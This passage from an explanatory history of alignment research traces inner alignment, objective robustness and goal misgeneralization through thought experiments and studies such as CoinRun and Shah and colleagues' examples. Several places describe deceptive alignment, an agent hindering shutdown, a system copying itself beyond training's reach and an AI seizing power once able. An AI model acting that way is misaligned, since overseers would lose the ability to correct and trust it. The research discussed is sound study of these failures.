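Hubinger's group contrasted inner alignment with "outer alignment", which means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend. A mesa-optimizer could behave badly even if its reward were safe to optimize, so solving outer alignment would not be enough. This argument directly challenged research plans that relied on getting the reward right, and of the motives for the split, it was probably the most immediately relevant to what people worked on.

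It is less convincing as a reason to separate wrong goals from lost competence. The agents that ran into lava in 2017 also had a correct reward, as does any system with a robustness problem under the gridworld rule. Anyone who already treated robustness as a category of problem therefore knew that a correct reward was not enough, and needed another reason to split that category.

Another reply is that correct rewards are too rare for the case to matter much. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues this for AI systems whose answers are scored by human graders. An aligned system probably would not always tell graders what they most wanted to hear, so graders who reward what they like are already selecting for the wrong behavior in training. On this view, many apparent failures of generalization would be cases of reward misspecification. That may well be right about how common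 the two problems are, but the distinction still holds, because correcting the graders' mistakes would not settle which goal a system learned from the corrected scores.

### Two axes

Mikulik developed *2-D Robustness* with Hubinger and two other co-authors while they were working on the paper about learned optimization, but it did not find a natural place there. The argument is short:

1. Training selects a mesa-optimizer for its performance on the training objective, so it should behave competently and as intended on the training distribution. Any trouble is likely to come from outside it.
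2. Outside it, the system can score poorly by breaking down, or by competently achieving some other objective.
3. A single number for robustness gives both failures a low value. Two numbers, roughly for "capabilities" and "alignment", would tell them apart.
4. More robustness is then not always better. Robust capabilities are good only insofar as the system's objective remains aligned as well, and for some systems people might prefer total confusion to competent pursuit of the wrong thing.

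Some arithmetic with the delivery robot shows how the fourth step works. Suppose the corridor in the second building ends at a fire door, and the robot loses an extra point of reward for every step it blocks the door. A robot at full speed takes 5 steps to reach the mail room or 20 to reach the fire door. One that copes less well with the new building takes twice as long, and one that breaks down at the entrance reaches neither.

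| Competence in the new building | Goal is the mail room | Goal is the end of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks down | −100 | −100 |
| Half speed | 40 | −160 |
| Full speed | 45 | −180 |

Each gain in competence raises the score if the robot has the right goal but lowers it if the robot has the wrong one, because the robot then spends more of its 100 steps in front of the fire door.

More capability robustness makes things worse only if a competent system can do something worse than fail. Without the fire door in the example, every entry in the right-hand column would be −100, and competence would make no difference.

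Hubinger and colleagues described one way that becoming more capable could make a system behave worse, even if its environment stayed the same. They called a system "suboptimality aligned" if it behaved well only because of some error or limitation. For example, a robot whose goal was to leave the building, but which mistook the mail room for the exit, would deliver the mail until its map improved.

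#### Greater harm

Mikulik considered resistance to human control worse than a breakdown, which would leave the agent unable to resist. A sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down if its capabilities carried over to situations in which people were trying to do so.

But competence also prevents harm. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had made both points a year earlier: a higher-performing agent is more likely to produce surprising unintended behavior, but it may also be better at avoiding unsafe states. The robot with the wrong goal steers around the cleaning cart, while the one that cannot make sense of glass may crash through a pane. The overloaded power grid in Amodei and colleagues' example would also result from a failure of competence, and it would do much more harm than a robot parked in a corridor.

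The harm a failure does therefore depends on the stakes, which wrong goal the system has, and whether it stays competent. For the systems of 2019, incompetence was plausibly the larger danger, and Hubinger's group wrote that machine learning systems at the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. The argument from greater harm was about future systems capable enough to obstruct correction. It seems sound for those systems, since obstructing people takes skill and a wrong goal can give them a reason to do it.

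#### No way to measure the axes

Mikulik conceded that researchers could measure robustness as one quantity but had no obvious way to measure his two axes. He offered the picture as an intuitive framing he found compelling.

A reader of the post suggested measuring the capability axis by inferring a reward function from the system's behavior in the new conditions, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward. A high count would mean that the original system had kept a lot of competence. This method would depend less on human judgment, but the reward function can be difficult to infer.

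### Whether scale helps

If capability failures are temporary and alignment failures are not, research on general robustness will look more successful than it is. One participant in a later discussion under *2-D Robustness* made this argument explicitly, saying that capability failures might go away as systems grow while alignment failures get worse, so telling them apart would help researchers judge how important and how neglected work on each is.

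The comment gives no reason why the two should differ, but a plausible one is that they affect the training reward differently. A model that misunderstands glass gets less reward in any training environment where glass matters, so more data and a larger network will tend to correct the misunderstanding. But if a model's goal matches the reward everywhere in training, the model loses no reward by pursuing it, and can get steadily better at doing so without anything in training correcting the goal.

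The best reply is that larger training runs usually include more varied data, which makes a proxy goal score worse. For a robot trained in a thousand buildings, "go to the end of the corridor" would be a poor proxy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also raises the possibility that capable agents will be easier to align, because they will already have learned concepts such as cooperation and fairness, so people will need less feedback to explain what they want.

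Hubinger and colleagues had considered what happens as training becomes extremely varied. A mesa-optimizer that behaves perfectly by the training objective must have learned that objective. It might have adopted the objective as its own, or acquired the goal of pursuing whatever it believes the training objective to be. Or it might have learned the objective only as a fact about what its trainers reward and kept a different goal, which is deceptive alignment. They thought there were more ways for training to produce deception than real alignment, but described the analysis as speculative.

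So the reply is convincing for simple proxies like red doors and corridors. It doesn't show that scale removes wrong goals in general, since a deceptive system would also stop making visible mistakes. Neither side had evidence about scale in 2020, and the argument for separating capabilities from objectives is weakest on this point.

### Wrong goals without internal search

Hubinger's group had defined a mesa-optimizer by its internal workings because any object has a behavioral objective of some kind, but a system that searches is more likely to have one worth knowing about. Even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The group acknowledged in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

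In December 2019, Matthew Barnett took up that weakness in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* The definition requires a system to search for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Barnett argued that humans, who are supposed to be the prime example, don't meet the definition because most human optimization is implicit. A simple network that heads for the nearest key in a maze doesn't meet it either, although it appears from the outside to maximize keys.

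Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk and which someone who replied to him traced back to Christiano. Part of his concern was that people who accepted the narrow definition might try to solve the problem by building tools to read the objective out of a neural network. If the network had no explicit objective, the tools would find nothing, but the system could still be dangerous.

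One commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* defended the narrower idea with an example about prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol never plans to escape, but she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on a way out. Bob's psychology is much closer to Carol's, but the prison needs to treat him like Alice. Five independent layers of security that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with probability $1 - 0.1^5$, or 99.999%, but Bob will look for a moment when all five fail together. A system that only sometimes searches for ways to achieve a wrong goal would be dangerous for the same reason. Another commenter agreed about the danger but noted that tools for finding an explicit objective might not work on Bob.

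Mikulik was willing to give up the claim that such systems are optimizers, but he wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the criterion that training used to select it. He regretted that the word "mesa-optimizer" tied the two claims together. He also thought Barnett's alternative, "malign generalization", gave up too much, because it does not refer to goals and he expected solutions to come from some specific view of how goal-directed systems work.

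#### The red-seeking lander

Readers had asked Barnett for a realistic case without internal search. He answered in January 2020 with *Malign generalization without internal search*, which describes an agent that classifies its situation and then carries out a fixed response. In his example, a lunar lander trains in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. It learns, for example, to run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50% when there is red ground to the left, and to run both at 35% when there is red ground directly below. If the lander later flies over a red crater and a blue landing pad, it will steer skilfully into the crater.

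These rules don't compare plans or score outcomes. Barnett pointed out that the lander locates the red ground perfectly, and that one could equally well describe it as having a different goal or as being mistaken about where the pad is. Learning more about the terrain would not correct its behavior.

He then imagined an agent with the same outer structure but far more powerful responses, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. Some of those responses would involve search. But the agent could still choose the wrong response, and a check for misaligned search would miss that.

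Hubinger disagreed, saying that the more elaborate agent was an optimizer whose objective depended on the situation. He thought it fitted the existing framework and would not be very hard to interpret. He accepted that simple agents could keep their capabilities while missing the intended objective. He was quite uncertain, but thought a system probably needed optimization before its capabilities were robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett replied that describing an objective full of special cases explains no more than writing out the agent's program.

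They agreed about the lander but disagreed about whether anything like it could become dangerous. That was enough to show that the category Mikulik had described was wider than mesa-optimization. In July 2020, *Why is pseudo-alignment "worse" than other ways ML can fail to generalize?* asked what the 2019 paper had added to the familiar fact that machine learning systems fail outside their training distribution. One of the paper's co-authors replied that it examined a subset of robustness problems in depth. He placed pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers within a larger class of systems whose capabilities and objectives generalize differently, and placed that class within robustness problems in general. He said the narrower classes were more concerning for safety. Another respondent conceded that people had already known about wrong goals, but said that robustness researchers had not been distinguishing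 them from capability failures.

### Hubinger's definitions of 2020

By late 2020, people were using "inner alignment" both for the narrow problem of mesa-optimizers and for any case in which capabilities generalize but objectives don't. In November 2020, Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* kept the term for the narrow problem and called the wider one "objective robustness".

| Term | Condition |
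|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. |
| Intent alignment | The best possible policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with humans. |
| Outer alignment | Every model that performs optimally on the training objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned. |
| Robustness | The agent performs well on its training objective even outside the training distribution. |
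| Objective robustness | The best possible policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the training objective. |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioral objective even outside the training distribution. |
| Inner alignment | The best possible policy for a mesa-optimizer's internal objective is impact aligned with the training objective. |

The phrase "the best possible policy" excludes mistakes, because objective robustness concerns what would happen if the agent pursued its apparent goal without error. Capability robustness concerns how well the agent actually pursues that goal.

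Hubinger linked the terms by three implications:

$$\text{inner alignment} \Rightarrow \text{objective robustness}$$

$$\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{objective robustness} \Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}$$

$$\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} \Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}$$

A mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should match its internal one, so if the internal objective agrees with the training objective, the behavioral objective will too. If the training objective also captures what people want, the agent's apparent goal is good. If the agent also pursues that goal competently in new conditions, its actions will be good.

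None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, an agent without internal search can have objective robustness, even though inner alignment doesn't apply to it. Inner and outer alignment together also don't guarantee good behavior, because the agent may still lack capability robustness.

In this scheme, the delivery robot that heads for the end of the corridor despite a correct reward has capability robustness but lacks objective robustness. The robot with the floor sensor has both, but fails because its reward is not outer aligned. Barnett's lander also lacks objective robustness, whether or not it is an optimizer. Deceptive alignment is a failure of inner alignment if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise a failure of objective robustness.

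The definitions are still informal, and some readers had trouble applying them. One wanted mathematical notation and at least a simple model. No learner can perform well under every conceivable change of conditions, so "performs well" off-distribution means little unless the relevant changes are specified. The same reader tested the third implication on a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Because the researcher's intentions are aligned but the result is a catastrophe, Hubinger's scheme implies that the researcher lacks capability robustness. The reader could not see how this was a lack of capability, since the researcher may be extremely good at building AI systems.

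## The experiments of 2021 and the new name of 2022

Until 2021, the case for separating wrong goals from lost competence rested on thought experiments, such as the maze with red doors and the lander that steers into a crater. That year, a small group of researchers produced the first demonstrations in trained agents, using standard reinforcement learning and simple arcade games. They released the results as "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning". A year later they renamed the paper "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", borrowing the new term from another group.

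### An AI Safety Camp project

The work began at AI Safety Camp, a program for collaborative research projects. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had each thought of demonstrating the failure. Lee Sharkey suggested the games and devised the experiment that became best known. The group released a preprint in May 2021. In June, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented the results on the forum LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr is the username of a member of the group).

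The researchers thought the problem might already seem obvious to many forum readers. They hoped to convince the wider field of machine learning, especially people who study out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, who usually dealt with models that either performed well in new conditions or did nothing useful. They wanted an example as memorable as CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. That example had made reward misspecification easy to explain.

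Langosco and colleagues later set out two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new environment, and there must be a proxy that matches the reward in training but not in the test. The lava world of 2017 met neither condition, because its agents trained on a single layout and the goal cell never moved.

The group used Procgen, a set of games with program-generated levels, which lets researchers test agents on levels the agents have never seen. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Most trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. With so many levels, an agent can't do well by memorizing a few and has to learn to handle obstacles in general. The networks were small and the games were simple, so the experiments could show that the failure was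 possible but not how common it would be in larger systems.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the experimenters put it in a random place that the agent could reach.

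The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues reported that the behavior was consistent across ten random seeds. The agents failed in almost exactly the same way as the delivery robot, since the reward was correct and they competently went to the wrong place.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, had preferred to separate capabilities from objectives less than Hubinger did, but he welcomed the results. He especially liked the CoinRun experiment because it showed particularly clearly that the capabilities were robust and the objective was not.

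#### Random coins in training

The group then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. A reader of the post, adamShimi, noted that doing this in just 2% of the levels cut the frequency of wrong-goal failures to about a third. If these agents also trained on 100,000 levels, 2% would be about 2,000 levels. Randomizing the coin in more levels reduced the failures further.

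This is good evidence for the single-problem view. Amodei and colleagues had recommended varied training for distributional shift in general, and here it worked on a wrong goal. But the agents had already trained on levels with widely varied platforms, enemies and obstacles, and the failure went away only when training also varied the coin's position. The experimenters knew to vary it because they had created the ambiguity themselves. Designers who don't know which proxy their system has learned would not know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also found goal misgeneralization in gridworld agents trained in randomized environments, so randomization isn't a complete remedy either.

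#### The invisible coin

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the group measured how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. This gave a failure rate for an agent that ignores the coin completely.

The real agents missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicted, even when they had trained only with the coin at the far right, so they didn't entirely ignore it. The most natural explanation is that seeing the coin somewhat influenced their path, though usually not enough to stop them from passing it. CoinRun is still a clear case of competent behavior directed at the wrong place, but "the agent wants to move right" simplifies what the agent had learned.

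#### Rising capability failures

The experimenters also counted failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. adamShimi pointed out that in the 2021 results these failures became more frequent as more of the training coins were placed randomly. He tentatively suggested that a few randomly placed coins teach an agent that it must do something more complicated than run right, before it is competent enough to do it.

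If he was right, wrong-goal failures may have fallen partly because the agents became less competent. An agent that dies halfway through a level can't run past the coin to the end, so it isn't counted as having the wrong goal. The numbers for the two kinds of failure are therefore linked, even though the concepts are independent.

In 2021, the group had counted both kinds of failure in the test levels, where the coin's position was always random. In the 2022 conference paper, Langosco and colleagues instead counted capability failures in the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. Their chart therefore compares competence in the training levels with goals in the test levels. The evidence that the agents stayed competent in the test levels is that they so often reached the far end.

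### What the CoinRun agent valued

Each agent has an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the agent does not use them when choosing actions. The actor can therefore steer toward different outcomes from the ones the critic rates highly.

An earlier article, *Understanding RL Vision*, had analyzed a CoinRun agent with tools that highlight which parts of the screen raise or lower the critic's estimate. On ordinary levels, that agent seemed to value the coin. jbkjr and Langosco reported that when the group ran the same agent on levels with a randomly placed coin, it too went right and collected the coin only by accident. On those levels, the tools generally no longer showed a positive value for the coin.

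Anyone who inspected this agent in training would probably have concluded that it had learned the right goal. This casts some doubt on Christiano's hope that inspecting a system in training could reveal the mechanism behind a wrong goal before it caused trouble. The result doesn't refute him, because he had said that the necessary tools did not yet exist, but it is an early example of inspection giving false reassurance about a very simple agent.

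Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the article, replied that there was "no doubt" the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He was more cautious about the analysis of its internal workings. The agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels were less familiar to it than the group had realized. The group had also used the unfamiliar levels both to choose which internal features to examine and to measure their effect on the critic. The coin might still have had an effect too weak for its feature to be selected.

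For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimates on 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had also learned a proxy.

Langosco's group made the end wall permeable and found that the critic's proxy was different from the actor's. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. An actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, although the reward was for the coin. The group called the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

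The experiment also showed which of two descriptions of the behavior was better, since "move right" and "go to the wall" imply the same behavior in every ordinary level. But the result complicates the idea that the agent learned a single goal. The critic is the nearest thing in this agent to an internal standard of success, yet inferring the agent's goal from it would have led to the wrong prediction at the wall. Langosco and colleagues noted that such a mismatch between the critic and the agent's behavior could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

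### Two mazes

In the first maze experiment, which developed an idea of Hubinger's, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of a randomly generated maze. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way to the upper right corner.

The group varied the training here too, this time by placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. They trained different agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere but, somewhat to the group's surprise, agents still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

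The corner was by then an imperfect proxy, but it was still useful because the cheese was always nearby. The random coins in CoinRun could be anywhere in the level, so running right was sometimes no help at all. This may be why a few exceptions helped so much more in CoinRun than in the mazes. Whatever the reason, the maze results are a reason not to treat 2% as a general estimate of how much variety is enough.

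The second maze removed position as a clue by putting the goal in a random place. In the version that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could follow either color or shape. It went for the yellow gem in about 91 of 102 trials (89%), excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner.

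The 2021 version used different objects, but the agent showed the same preference for color. After training with a yellow gem, it almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. The preference therefore doesn't seem to depend on the particular objects, and presumably comes from the kinds of solution that the network and learning algorithm tend to find.

It is less clear that this agent had a wrong goal. Training rewarded it for reaching a yellow line and gave no indication of whether color or shape mattered. The conference paper said that the behavior would be goal misgeneralization if the designers had meant the agent to collect lines rather than gems. If they had meant it to collect yellow things, the same behavior would be a success. The experiment shows that a correct reward in training can leave the goal undetermined, but whether the agent failed depends on what the designers intended,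 which the training data does not show.

### Keys and chests

The fourth experiment uses a maze of keys and chests that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent picks up keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent did well by looking for them. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

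The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of the keys. This brought no extra reward and delayed the reward they could earn. Sometimes an agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

This experiment extends the results to a proxy that never matched the reward exactly. In the other games, going to the proxy was always as good as going to the real goal until the group varied the training. Here, collecting keys was only a means of earning the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggested that the agent may have learned to value keys because it collected them more often than it opened chests.

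They described the learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". adamShimi wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would fit just as well. An agent with that goal would eventually do everything its designers wanted, but inefficiently, which is a much milder failure. An agent that chases pictures of keys in its own inventory is also arguably mistaken about what is in the maze, as well as wanting too many keys. Of the four experiments, this one is the hardest to describe as fully competent pursuit of one wrong goal.

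### How the paper changed its terms

The paper's title and its description of the failure changed at different times.

| Version | Title | Description in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Conference listing, 2021 | Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning | out-of-distribution robustness failure |
| Conference paper, July 2022 | Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning | out-of-distribution robustness failure |
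| Revision of 7 September 2022 | Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning | out-of-distribution generalization failure |

The 2021 listing, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), names only Langosco and Sharkey from the group. They already argued there that objective robustness failures carry different risks from the robustness problems researchers usually considered, because the agents use their capabilities to pursue the wrong objective.

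By the time Langosco and colleagues presented the work at ICML in July 2022, they had replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization". They still called it a robustness failure, and the first keyword on their poster page was "DL: Robustness" (DL stands for deep learning). The old wording also remained in one label in the paper's CoinRun chart, which referred to a "fully objective nonrobust" agent.

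The conference paper's footnote on the new term explained that "goal" meant goal-directed behavior in general and not just a place the agent has to reach, but it did not give the term's source. In the September revision, Langosco and colleagues added that they had adopted the term from Shah and colleagues, whose paper they cited as forthcoming, and in the acknowledgements they thanked Rohin Shah for proposing it. "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" came out on 4 October 2022, more than two months after the term had appeared in the conference paper.

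In the revision, Langosco and colleagues explained that they changed the name because they wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and did not want two terms for the same phenomenon. The first reason makes sense because machine learning researchers commonly use "objective" to mean the reward or loss. A reader who saw "objective robustness failure" without its definition might think something was wrong with the reward.

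They did not explain the change from "robustness failure" to "generalization failure", which extended well beyond the abstract. The conference paper's discussion of OOD robustness became a discussion of OOD generalization in the revision, and a learned objective that had been "not robust" was now one that "misgeneralizes". They may have wanted the rest of the vocabulary to match the new name. In a footnote, they said they avoided a different term, mesa-optimization, because they wanted to emphasize the connection to OOD generalization and not depend on a notion of optimization.

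Under its new name, goal misgeneralization still belonged to the wider family of failures under distributional shift. Langosco and colleagues claimed that it was "a natural category" within that family, comparable to adversarial robustness failures (errors that someone causes by deliberately altering the input), because it has its own causes and poses its own problems. They also said that earlier research on out-of-distribution generalization had mostly not distinguished it from failures of capability.

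The revision also worded one result more cautiously. The conference paper said that the CoinRun agent's behavior "demonstrates" that it had learned to move right, and the revision changed this to "suggests". The weaker word seems right, because the agents missed fewer coins than the invisible-coin baseline predicted.

David Krueger, who joined the project after the first preprint, proposed some of the larger additions, including the experiment that varied the cheese's position and a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which the paper tested in a gridworld.

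### Examples beyond the games

Shah and colleagues wanted to show that the failure also occurs outside reinforcement learning, and they presented examples from several kinds of learning system. This was a bolder claim than Langosco and colleagues had made in the earlier paper. They had restricted themselves to reinforcement learning partly because it offers a formal way to separate capabilities from goals. Capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. They thought the two were hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples.

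In the first gridworld, an agent could collect apples and shields, which protected it from monsters. Shields were much more important during the short training episodes. In longer episodes, the agent should have switched to apples, but it kept collecting shields.

In a second gridworld, the agent never stopped learning, so there was no separate test phase. It became good at chopping down trees and chopped them as fast as it could until none were left, when it should have left enough for the trees to grow back. The trees eventually returned and the agent recovered, but it could never have recovered if the environment had been changed slightly so that trees could not return once they were all gone.

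Shah and colleagues argued that goal misgeneralization can occur even in a system that keeps learning after its release, where there is no fixed line between training and use. Whenever such a system acts, one can treat its current situation as the test and everything before it as training. In this example, the forest becomes unfamiliar because the agent has been chopping it down. The agent therefore causes the distributional shift itself, and the damage may be permanent before further learning can correct its behavior. Shah and colleagues also mentioned that a much more capable system might copy itself to a server where training could no longer change it.

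Their third example was Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. The researchers gave it a prompt with a few worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an arithmetic expression. It then asked redundant questions even when the expression contained no unknowns. The "training" for this task consisted only of the examples in the prompt, and the network's parameters did not change.

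The fourth experiment came from an existing project on cultural transmission, in which an agent learns by following an expert. In training, the expert visited colored spheres in the right order. When the researchers replaced it with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was losing reward. It had apparently learned to imitate its partner, which had worked as well in training as learning the correct order.

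### How much coaxing the examples took

A demonstration is less impressive if it took a hundred setups to produce. In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked how hard the examples had been to find and whether they had needed much "coaxing". Rohin Shah answered from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong.

He said that the cultural transmission example and the one from InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, had come easily, as the researchers had found both in existing systems. The Gopher example was also easy. The researchers thought a system might come to value gathering information for its own sake, so they devised a task to test this, and it worked immediately.

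The gridworlds took more effort. The researchers wanted an agent that would overvalue shields from the beginning, and they had to adjust the setup a lot to get clean results. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so they made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version, the agent seemed to wander without competent planning. Shah wasn't sure why, but thought the apples and shields might have been so close together that planning helped little.

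The researchers originally intended the tree gridworld to include shields too, but they could not find an algorithm that worked for it. The agent typically didn't even learn to collect the shields. After a good deal of effort, they removed the shields and got the simpler environment working fairly quickly.

The difficulties help show what the failure requires. Langosco and colleagues had said that an agent must first learn robust capabilities, and here the researchers often struggled to train agents that had them. Adjusting a game until the agent is competent enough to pursue any goal is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but the resulting gridworlds don't show how often goal misgeneralization would occur in environments that nobody had designed to produce it.

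Shah also mentioned attempts that did not make it into the paper. In one, the researchers suspected that a language model asked to summarize news articles might learn that stating facts about the world is important, and would therefore make up facts when it summarized essays that contained none. As Shah remembered it, the model did sometimes make up facts, but overall its behavior seemed like "weird stuff" rather than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

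Leaving this case out was sensible, since the paper was meant to illustrate a concept, but the published examples are therefore more clear-cut than the failures the researchers encountered. The discarded case had some features of a wrong goal and some of plain incompetence, and anyone sorting real failures into those two categories will have to deal with cases like it.

### InstructGPT

The example closest to a commercial product was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed answers to harmful questions, such as how best to rob a grocery store. The model seemed to have learned to be helpful in training and to pursue that goal competently even when its designers would have wanted it to refuse.

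However, OpenAI had told the labelers, who rated the model's answers in training, to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. They might therefore have given a high rating to a detailed answer about robbing a shop. In that case the model would be doing what its training rewarded, and the failure would be reward misspecification.

Shah and colleagues asked the researchers who had trained InstructGPT how labelers would have rated such an answer. The researchers guessed that the ratings would have varied a lot, with some high and others low. Shah and colleagues then suggested testing how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the model's answer was goal misgeneralization. Otherwise it was specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed reward.

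Suppose ten labelers compare the detailed answer with a polite refusal. If seven prefer the refusal, the ratings favor refusing overall, and the model has generalized badly from a reasonable reward. If seven prefer the answer, the reward itself was wrong. The model could give the same advice in the same words in both cases, so an observer could not tell from its behavior which failure had occurred.

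The delivery robots were easier to classify because their designers could look up the score each one earned. With InstructGPT, the score depends on what a group of people with differing opinions would have said about an answer they may never have seen. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* therefore treats the case as speculative and goal misgeneralization as a conjectured cause.

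Shah and colleagues expected this kind of classification to become harder as systems grew more complicated. Researchers would have more trouble collecting and analyzing the ratings a system had received, and working out what raters would have said about answers it never gave.

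## The objection that the new name relabels known failures

Someone could accept all of these experiments and still doubt that a new name was needed. Machine learning already had terms for similar failures, and Rohin Shah, who proposed the new term, had been reluctant to divide failures of generalization too sharply. Others found the vocabulary misleading, either because "misgeneralization" implies that there is a natural way to generalize correctly, or because they disagreed with how researchers divided inner from outer alignment. Most of these critics wrote separately, in forum comments and questions, and some of their positions conflict.

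### Forum questions in 2020

In February 2020, a forum user asked how a failure of inner alignment differed from a lack of robustness, since both make a system behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar inputs. The user could construct a difference only by assuming that an AI system has intentions separate from its competence. A self-driving car that had only encountered sunny weather might miss a red light in the snow and crash, even though it "wanted" to bring its passengers home. A far more advanced system might help people only because they would otherwise delete it, and seize power once it could. But a reinforcement learning agent just receives inputs and selects actions, and the user couldn't identify an intention in it.

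Hubinger agreed that inner alignment was a robustness problem, but not the only one. He thought it fairly reasonable to separate competence from intent, and pointed to his maze example, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal even though it isn't obviously running an internal search.

Researchers can predict where the maze agent will go without finding an intention inside it. This deals with the worry about intentions, but it doesn't show that goal misgeneralization was a new phenomenon.

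One respondent to the July 2020 question about what was new in pseudo-alignment gave a different defense, saying that "generalization failure" makes people picture a model that fitted noise instead of useful patterns. A pseudo-aligned system has learned correctly, in the sense that it has acquired knowledge and uses it, but it doesn't do what its designers intended. That is a good reason to want a different phrase, but a skeptic could accept it and still say that researchers had known about the failure for years.

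### Causal confusion and shortcuts

In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues used the term "causal confusion" for a problem in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. The system has a record of what the expert saw and did, but not of which things the expert saw caused each action. Suppose the delivery robot learns from recordings of a human driver, and a lamp on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes. The robot may learn to brake when the lamp is on. When the robot drives by itself, nothing turns the lamp on, so the robot never brakes.

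Causal confusion explains why a system might learn the wrong thing, but doesn't settle whether the system will stay competent afterwards. This robot crashes, which isn't skilful pursuit of another goal. If it had instead learned from rewards, and mistaken the end of the corridor for the cause of its reward, it could drive well to the wrong place for much the same reason. So the concept covers some cases of goal misgeneralization and some of lost competence.

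"Shortcut learning" is closer. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used it in 2020 for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. The usual examples are image classifiers that rely on a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Shah and colleagues accept that one can view such cases as goal misgeneralization, and they list several from earlier research:

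- A classifier of skin lesions was more likely to call an image malignant if there was a ruler in it.
- A system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays predicted the disease more often for images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health.
- A controversial system claimed to identify criminals from photographs of faces. Critics suggested that the supposed non-criminals were smiling and the others frowning. (Shah and his co-authors say that they don't endorse this research.)
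- Researchers deliberately trained a classifier on wolves that all had snow in the picture, and it went on to call an animal a wolf whenever there was snow.

The wolf paper was published in 2016, six years before the new definition, and the tank parable that Taylor and colleagues retold was already old by then. If a classifier that detects snow instead of wolves has a misgeneralized goal, the critics are right that the phenomenon was already known.

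But it isn't clear that the classifiers satisfy the 2022 definition, which requires a system that could do the intended task after a little tuning. A network that learned to detect snow may have learned very little about wolves, and teaching it to recognize them might take nearly as long as training a new one. For all four classifiers, Shah and colleagues list the retained capability only as "image feature detection", which almost any image classifier has. Saying that the classifier has the goal of detecting snow also adds little, because "it responds to snow" predicts the same labels. The CoinRun agent's goal, by contrast, summarizes hundreds of different movements around obstacles that vary from level to level.

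### Underspecification

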